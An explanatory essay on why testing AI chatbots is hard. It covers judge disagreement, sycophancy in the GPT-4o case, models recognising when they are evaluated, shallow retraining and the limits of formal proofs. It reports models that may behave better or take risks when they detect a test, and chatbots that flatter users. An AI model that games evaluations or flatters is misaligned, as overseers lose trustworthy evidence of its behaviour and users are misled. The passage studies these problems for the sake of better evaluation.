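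Using language models as judges moves the problem to the judges. The three judges used by Zhang and colleagues agreed with one another on about 72 per cent of answers on average. They found a problem with 40 per cent of answers on average, and judges who flagged answers at random at that rate would agree 52 per cent of the time. Their agreement therefore covered only about 42 per cent of the distance between chance and perfect agreement, a measure known as *Fleiss' kappa*.

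In one case, a parent asked the chatbot for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and it supplied one that contained no false statements. OpenAI's o3 rated the response as compliant with the rules, but Claude 4 Sonnet rated it as a violation of the rule on factual accuracy because it left out two well-established theories. The researchers checked such disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the rules rather than carelessness.

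Testers can sometimes avoid the problem by comparing two outputs, a technique called *metamorphic testing*. They might submit the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a rival's. If the chatbot praises the essay only when told the user wrote it, something is wrong, even if nobody knows how good the essay is. This test would catch a chatbot that changes its opinion to please people, but not one that praises every essay equally.

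OpenAI's expert testers had no agreed standard for "slightly off", yet their judgment turned out to be better evidence than the figures. OpenAI later promised to let such impressions block a release even when user trials look good. That makes sense after this case, but it also gives a few people's taste more influence over what counts as a failure.

### Models that can recognise tests

A language model that can tell tests from ordinary use may behave more carefully when tested, just as people often drive more carefully when they see a police car. Its test results would then be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was.

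The 2026 study used AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which the 2026 study cites, the best figures were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks where models act as agents. The two studies used different records and questions, so their figures don't measure progress over the year. But in the 2026 study, the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

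These figures show what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues point out that the question may prompt suspicion, that a model might not answer honestly, and that public records may differ from a company's real traffic. The models also often mistook real use for tests. In one experiment, six models judged real coding conversations with replies written by themselves or each other, and about half of their answers classed the conversations as tests.

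Other researchers have looked for signs that models recognise tests without being asked whether they are in one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal states of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and real ones. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20 per cent of cases early in training and 80 per cent later. However, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested in the tasks it used. This is only a lower bound on how often they recognised a test, since a model can do so without mentioning it.

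Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters if this changes what it does. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered internal activity associated with recognising tests, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. A model that recognises a test might behave better, or it might take risks because nothing real is at stake. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a new model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

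This can change the earlier calculation a lot. Suppose a model recognises that it is being tested in 80 per cent of 3,000 tests, and behaves well whenever it does. Only the other 600 tests are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, so the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. The testers would not know this, because all 3,000 results would look the same.

OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that GPT-4o hid its flattery during testing. The trial users probably saw the flattery and liked it, so the model could pass without recognising that it was being tested.

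### Training on discovered failures

Once developers discover a failure, they can train the model on examples of what it should have done. This may correct the behavior they noticed without changing what caused it. Suppose a chatbot praises every business plan, and its developers train it on a thousand frank replies to bad plans. The chatbot could fit these examples by becoming frank about everything, or by becoming frank about business plans while still flattering novelists. Further tests on business plans would not show which had happened. If the new examples resemble tests more than real conversations, the model might even learn to be frank only when a request looks like a test.

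Even so, retraining sometimes works. It made Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier much harder to fool, though far from immune. Moving the coin in a small share of training levels had a large effect on the CoinRun agents. Shah and colleagues' agent then collected coins in places where they had never appeared during its training, so it had learned more than the specific cases it was trained on.

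Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of how developers test and train language models. Some researchers hold that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its underlying representations. Ulurmak and Kurban treat this as a hypothesis about particular models and methods. Developers can get some evidence about their own model by leaving a whole subject out of the retraining and then testing the chatbot on it. If a chatbot retrained only on business plans and recipes also becomes frank about novels, the change has probably gone beyond the training examples.

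OpenAI's first remedy, a new system prompt, reduced much of the harm within hours but could not have changed the weights that produced the flattery. Its second, restoring the old version, replaced those weights but also removed any improvements the update contained.

### What a proof can add

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a program, while a test covers only the inputs somebody tries. The factorial program from the earlier example correctly returns 1 for 0. If it returns the right answer for some whole number *k*, it also returns the right answer for *k* + 1, because it multiplies the answer for *k* by *k* + 1. It is therefore right for every whole number from 0 up, which no amount of testing could establish.

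Yet the program gives a wrong answer for 13 on some computers because their integers have only 32 bits. The proof assumes that integers can be any size. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm or an abstract machine, but that only observation can establish what a physical computer will do. Engineers can narrow this gap by including the 32-bit limit in the proof, which would have exposed the fault, but the proof would still depend on their description of the chip being accurate.

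Proofs would have a further limit even with perfect hardware. Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification suits the world. In 1960 an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack when its radar had picked up the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for. If the specification had the same omission, a valid proof that the program met it would not have prevented the false alarm.

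For some neural networks, engineers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the label on a given picture. Such a proof would rule out the panda attack for that picture, but it would not show that the original label was right. Flattery is harder to rule out, because nobody has a formula that separates it from deserved praise. OpenAI did have a formula for its reward, but a proof that the April update earned the highest possible reward would have shown only that training had succeeded. The chatbot might have flattered people even more.
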